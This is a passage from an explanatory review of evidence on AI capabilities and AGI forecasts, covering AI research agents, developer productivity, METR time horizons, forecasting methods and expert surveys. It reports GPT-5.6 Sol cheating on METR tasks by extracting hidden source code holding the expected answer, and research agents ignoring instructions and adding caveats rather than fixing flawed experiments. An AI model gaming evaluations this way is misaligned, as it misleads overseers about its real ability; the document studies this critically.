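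The researchers did this with two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for experiments on graphics processors.

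The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but gave up on them too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried six measurements it had designed by hand. When none worked, it concluded that nothing inside the model could help, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

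More feedback didn't solve the problem. AI reviewers criticised the drafts for many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewers were, because they might have rejected a good paper too.

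Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The scores were near the bottom of the scale, which is more informative than rejection alone because NeurIPS rejects most human submissions. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same failings. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

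The result suggests that agents could help the 2023 search more with building candidates than with extending the test bench. An agent that can do the engineering could implement and train new designs, and the search would then use the score to choose which to keep. But these agents lacked the judgement needed to decide what a new test should measure or when a line of research has failed.

### Software companies and developers

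Studies of organisations measure what happens when people and AI work together. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), is also a natural test of Goodhart's law, because it follows 802 developers at a company that told its staff to double their output of pull requests. Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level.

The researchers found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output began to rise when each developer started to use AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. If developers were only responding to pressure, one would expect the increase to come immediately after the announcement.

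These checks are good evidence that the developers wrote more code, but not that the company got twice the value. The developers also worked about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes corrected old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

Acceptance of a pull request is also a weaker standard than the one the METR maintainers applied. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in its sample of open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. A pull request accepted without review may have been accepted only because nobody looked at it closely.

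#### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. They counted commits, which are recorded changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

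Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the developers started 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software. App stores received more new apps, but total usage did not rise. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives different figures, but also shows a much smaller rise in releases (20 per cent) than in code written (741 per cent).

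Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula from economics shows the effect:

output = (½ A^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the work that people still do, and both start at 1. The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, but the equal weights are an assumption. If A rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even if A grew without limit, output would rise by only 26 per cent.

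The formula can't show why people still do the rest of the work. They may do it because AI is bad at it, or because companies don't yet trust AI with it. Total usage is also an odd measure of an AI system's ability, because people have limited time for apps, however good the apps are.

### Results beyond set tests

AI systems have also done things that nobody had done before, which a system that had only learned its tests could not do. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, and OpenAI announced two new results about the gaps between prime numbers when it released GPT-6 Astra. The strength of this evidence depends on who or what checked each result.

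| Result | How it was checked |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025), a Google DeepMind search that uses language models to rewrite programs, improved on known solutions to problems in mathematics and computing | A computer ran and scored each program |
| Agents found ways to train a small language model faster than a human baseline (2026) | Automatic measurements of training speed and model quality |
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) wrote three papers, one of which scored high enough for a conference workshop | Reviewers who did not know which papers were by AI |
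| Zochi (2025) produced a paper for a leading language-research conference | Conference reviewers, according to its developer; people helped to prepare the paper and answer the reviewers |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) produced two results on prime gaps | OpenAI's announcement is the company's own claim; a proof also needs independent mathematicians or a proof-checking program |

Automatic checks are the most convincing of these. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous 1969 method requires. Anyone can confirm that the method works by doing the algebra, so it doesn't matter how the system found it.

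Peer review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that reviewers accept.

AlphaEvolve is good evidence that selecting by score can produce something new. But for matrix multiplication, the score measures the goal exactly, because the goal is a correct method that uses fewer multiplications. The 2023 search would have to use a proxy for general intelligence, and AlphaEvolve's success with an exact measure doesn't show that a proxy would work as well.

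### Telling the explanations apart

The studies differ in which causes of a gap they can rule out.

| Study | What it can rule out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer reviews | Slow adoption and long tasks, since tests and maintainers judged the same short pieces of code | Whether better instructions would close the gap |
| Remote Labor Index | Slow adoption, since the agents worked alone | Which missing skills cause most of the failures |
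| Shadow evaluations | Slow adoption and a lack of engineering skill | Whether the agents' judgement was poor from the start or got worse over several days |
| Developer studies | A failure to use AI at all | Whether AI could do the remaining human work if companies let it |

METR recorded why code was rejected, and these reasons distinguish between the two explanations its study design leaves open. Some code passed the tests but didn't solve the problem, so the score overstated the model's ability to do what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Other code worked but was hard to maintain, which points to a skill the tests never covered. Both problems were common enough to matter, so stricter tests would close only part of the gap.

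The freelance results are the best evidence on long tasks. A model's success rate did not fall as the hours a professional had needed went up, which doesn't fit a simple account in which errors accumulate. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Missing skills therefore explain the failures better than project length does. The evidence is limited because even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, so there are few successes at each length. Human hours may also be a poor guide to how many steps an AI system needs. In programming, however, tasks that take people longer do tend to be harder for AI, and METR's time horizon, a measure often used in forecasts, relies on that pattern.

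In the shadow evaluations, the agents ignored some instructions as the days went on, so they seem unreliable over long tasks. But one agent made its most damaging choice within the first five hours, which may reflect poor judgement instead. An experiment could separate the two causes by having the original authors choose the research direction and leaving the rest to the agent. If the papers became much better, poor judgement would be the main problem, and if the agents still ignored instructions, the length of the task would matter too.

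A company could let AI agents review and release software without waiting for people in some randomly chosen projects. If releases rose sharply in those projects and faults did not, slow adoption would explain much of the gap Demirer and colleagues found. If faults rose as well, people had probably been doing something the agents could not.

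## Forecasts and expert surveys

Forecasters rarely have experiments like these to rely on. Most extend the trend of a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily, and decide what level would count as general intelligence or let AI take over AI research. The resulting date depends on how closely the measure tracks generality, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is about that.

### Time horizons

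Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
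3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and b equal to 1, the agent has a 67 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80 per cent horizon is only 30 minutes.

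The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

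METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Predicting a date for AGI from the software horizon therefore requires assuming either that other abilities will follow the same trend after a delay, or that software skills will be enough because AI can use them to improve itself.

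#### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every d days, then after D days it has grown by a factor of 2^(D/d). METR (2026) found in January that d depends heavily on which models the trend includes. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about five more doublings:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | When the horizon would reach a working month |
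|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, and with METR's previous set it was 165 days from 2023. The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasts, because METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models could do nearly everything in the set, and since May METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

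#### GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can affect the result even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
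|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At the doubling times above for the periods since 2023 and 2024, that equals 13 to 20 months of progress, so the choice of scoring rule could move a forecast by more than a year. An architecture search that selected only on score would rate Sol as a 270-hour model and favour designs that cheat in the same way.

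#### Longer and less checkable tasks

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

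This last result bears on the 2023 dispute over whether AI systems could extend the test bench themselves. According to METR, late-2026 models can't yet do this well, though they do very well on many existing tests.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Other forecasters accept that benchmarks leave things out and try to estimate how long those things will take. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for this "benchmarks and gaps" method. An early version, from around the end of 2024, goes as follows.

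1. Choose an endpoint. Here it is AI that makes progress in AI algorithms about five times as fast as it would be without any AI from after 2024. Almost complete automation of research engineering, along with average skill at choosing experiments, should be enough.
2. Predict when AI will reach the top of a relevant benchmark. The forecaster used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and gave a 50 per cent chance of this by the end of 2025.
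3. List what a system with a top score might still lack. The main gaps were working on longer tasks, coping with poor feedback, handling large codebases, and being much cheaper or faster than people. The forecaster also allowed for gaps that nobody had thought of.
4. Estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.
5. Adjust for changes in computing power and for the help that AI gives to research along the way.

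The forecaster thought the fivefold speed-up quite plausible by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year later.

The date depends mainly on the fourth step. Suppose three gaps would each take a year to close at the old rate, one after another, and AI doubles the speed of research. Closing all three would then take 18 months. If one of them needed five years instead of one, the total would be 42 months, even though the benchmark result would be the same.

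One critic, a programmer who uses language models at work, argued that benchmark trends give a biased estimate of how fast gaps close. Developers can quickly improve whatever they can measure, and an ability is a gap largely because nobody measures it well. The programmer noted that models in early 2025 beat most people at coding tests but couldn't do the programmer's job for even an hour without help.

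The original forecaster expected the method to become more reliable as benchmarks improved. METR's judgement tasks are a step in this direction because they begin to measure how models cope with poor feedback. The results so far mostly suggest that this gap is real, but they don't yet show how quickly it is closing.

#### Is progress ahead of schedule?

Two commentators who compared *AI 2027* with events in November 2026 came to opposite conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers AI research several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's study of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers real abilities far behind it, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent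 of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies.

Zvi and Naam could both be right. Zvi's evidence is mainly about how fast benchmark scores are rising, while Naam's is about work that employees needed done. If scores are rising faster than usefulness, as the programmer's argument implies, the two measures should diverge. But the evidence also covers different companies, because Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the comparison is inconclusive.

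### Could an essential ability be missing from the trend?

Byrnes objected to the RE-Bench forecast on the grounds that a steady trend is a poor guide if general intelligence depends on something the tests don't measure. The benchmark's tasks involve carrying out fairly clear plans, whereas he thinks AGI needs ideas as new as the transformer once was. AI might become excellent at engineering but give little help with such ideas, in which case people would have to come up with them before AI could take over the research.

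Byrnes's example was belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of linked events, which Judea Pearl published in 1982. It needs so little computing that people could have used it decades earlier, so Byrnes doubted that more computers or faster programmers would have brought it forward. One researcher replied that somebody had in fact invented the method around 1960 to correct errors in transmitted data, a connection that this researcher and others recognised in 1996. Another participant added that the real breakthrough came from combining the earlier version, which allowed approximate answers but had only one use, with Pearl's, which applied to many problems but required exact answers.

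The example therefore became evidence for the other side, because an AI that had read every paper might have made the connection in the 1960s. It also supports the 2023 commenter's idea that published techniques include valuable combinations nobody has tried. It is weaker evidence about ideas that nobody has published in any form.

#### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, debated the same question at greater length in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski gives about a 60 per cent chance that AI will surpass people at almost everything by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gives a less than 4 per cent chance that the leading companies' current work will produce AGI by then.

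Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He is therefore very uncertain about when general intelligence will arrive and spreads his probability over many decades.

He thinks that when an AI system does something that seemed to require general intelligence, most observers consider only the possibility that the system is more general than they thought. Another possibility is that the task requires less generality than they thought. Either could explain Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3.

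He also argues that training data leave out most of what matters. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but rarely record the false starts and small mental habits that led to them, so a model learns from the results of discovery rather than the process. A child, by contrast, largely works out what a chair is before learning the word.

Finally, training mostly rewards single attempts at short tasks. Evolution could favour a small genetic change because of its effect on a mind over twenty years. The 2023 search has the same limitation as training, because nobody could wait even a year for each candidate's score.

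Demski agrees that the models of the time were poor at new and creative work, but gives several reasons to expect this to change:

- AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones ran out. Imitating human text limits a model to what people can write. Training on human judgements raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checkable answers raises it further.
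- Developers can keep fixing weaknesses one at a time. A failed experiment in AI research costs little, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence first.
- AI doesn't need every human ability to speed up research, only those that research uses. The others can come later.
- Learning from little data may not be a fundamental problem. In a competition called BabyLM, researchers trained models of the usual kind on about as much language as a person encounters, and reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

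Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed by the last point because GPT-2 was far weaker than the models people were excited about. He also doubted that automating routine work would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. In his view, most researchers never have the kind of idea he thinks AGI needs, and freeing up their time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas. Demski asked why AI should depend on rare ideas rather than progress like ordinary software, where steady work can make a program ten or a hundred times faster.

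They disagree most about whether near-term AI designs and training data contain enough to produce the missing abilities. More benchmark scores of the usual kind would do little to settle this, because Benson-Tilsen expects scores to rise either way. Time might help more, because Demski would sharply lower his forecast for each year after 2030 if nothing extraordinary had happened by then. He notes that spending on computers can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond that date.

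### AI systems doing AI research

The route from software skill to AGI depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects AI companies' own figures on this. At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and users of an early version of Claude Mythos reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

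All of these figures measure activity or opinion. A large increase in code may produce a much smaller increase in progress, just as the software developers' code grew much faster than their releases. Technical workers surveyed by METR gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times.

According to Zvi's account of METR's study at Anthropic, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders can't check an important part of the argument. The study relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it shows that benchmark scores are rising faster. Whether generality is rising as fast depends on how well the index measures it.

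#### Can the process sustain itself?

A doubling of speed doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Improvements get harder to find, so better AI has to add research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

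Efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, measured in points on Epoch's index. Each extra point must then raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 per cent.

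Tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. At a gain of 9 per cent per point, this makes research about 1.9 times as productive. But tripling efficiency again within a year takes three times the effort, so the rest has to come from more people and more computers. If those stopped growing, progress would slow.

The estimate is from September, before METR's study of Anthropic, and the 9 per cent figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR's result makes that more plausible, but it doesn't show that the process has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too.

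Even a self-sustaining process might not produce general intelligence. In one version of the model, AI gets rapidly better at the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms, while the broad abilities that the economy needs improve much more slowly. In another, AI speeds up only part of the research. If two training processes use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one, total efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no computing.

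Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and computing power, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes much more. This is a problem for an architecture search because the experiments in earlier sections succeeded mostly with small networks, where a trial takes minutes or hours, and a better AI designer doesn't much reduce the time or computing power a full-sized trial needs.

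### The two-year forecast

The 2023 commenter forecast AGI two years after a large search begins. This forecast isn't extrapolated from a trend and gives little indication of the calendar date. It hasn't been properly tested, because nobody has run such a search at full scale on a broad test bench.

It is easier to assess the commenter's premise that the search would cover more techniques in a year or two than people had since the field began. If research effort has doubled every five years, everything done so far amounts to about seven years of work at the current rate, and a two-year search would have to go about 3.6 times as fast as the field does now. That is above METR's range for Anthropic, but not absurdly far above it. If effort has doubled every three years, the search would need to be only 2.2 times as fast.

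The premise is therefore more plausible than it probably looked in 2023, if progress on Epoch's index is a fair guide to how many techniques researchers can try. Whether it leads to AGI is much less certain. The missing techniques would have to be in the library or easy to reach from it, which Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen doubt. The test bench would also have to detect AGI, and METR's models could not design useful evaluations.

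A fixed delay of two years is also hard to defend. A search in 2098 would probably have far more computing power and a larger library than one in 2030, so it should finish sooner if the plan works at all. The search could succeed without self-sustaining acceleration, since a company could keep paying for more computers. But the commenter wanted candidates to help design their successors, and the estimate of 9 per cent suggests that this help doesn't yet make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

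### What surveys add

Surveys avoid the choice of a single trend by asking many people for their overall judgement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted, report the results of a large survey of AI researchers. Its median dates moved a long way between the 2022 and 2023 rounds:

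| Milestone | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the 2023 medians is strange, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The RAND review's explanation is that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. A more likely explanation is that people give very different answers when they imagine occupations instead of tasks. The review also notes that wording changes can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

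In a 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This suggests that many researchers share Byrnes's view that important ideas are missing. The result is often read as scepticism about AGI in general, but someone could give that answer and still expect an automated search to find a better approach. The question also doesn't specify what counts as a current approach, which matters because developers have changed their training methods several times.

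Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, and they have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave about a 9 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave about 2 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that software forecasts made a month earlier already seemed much too conservative.

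These errors are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving on benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that AGI will arrive earlier than experts expect. A forecaster can underestimate how fast scores will rise and also overestimate how much a high score means, and these mistakes push an AGI forecast in opposite directions.

Surveys can show what informed people believe, how much they disagree, and how far their answers depend on the question. They can't provide much independent evidence that scores track generality, because respondents see the same published scores as everyone else. The RAND review finds that even people with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A more useful survey would ask respondents to predict how the top systems on a named set of benchmarks will perform on jobs that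 nobody has yet tested them on. Researchers could then test the systems on those jobs and see who was right.
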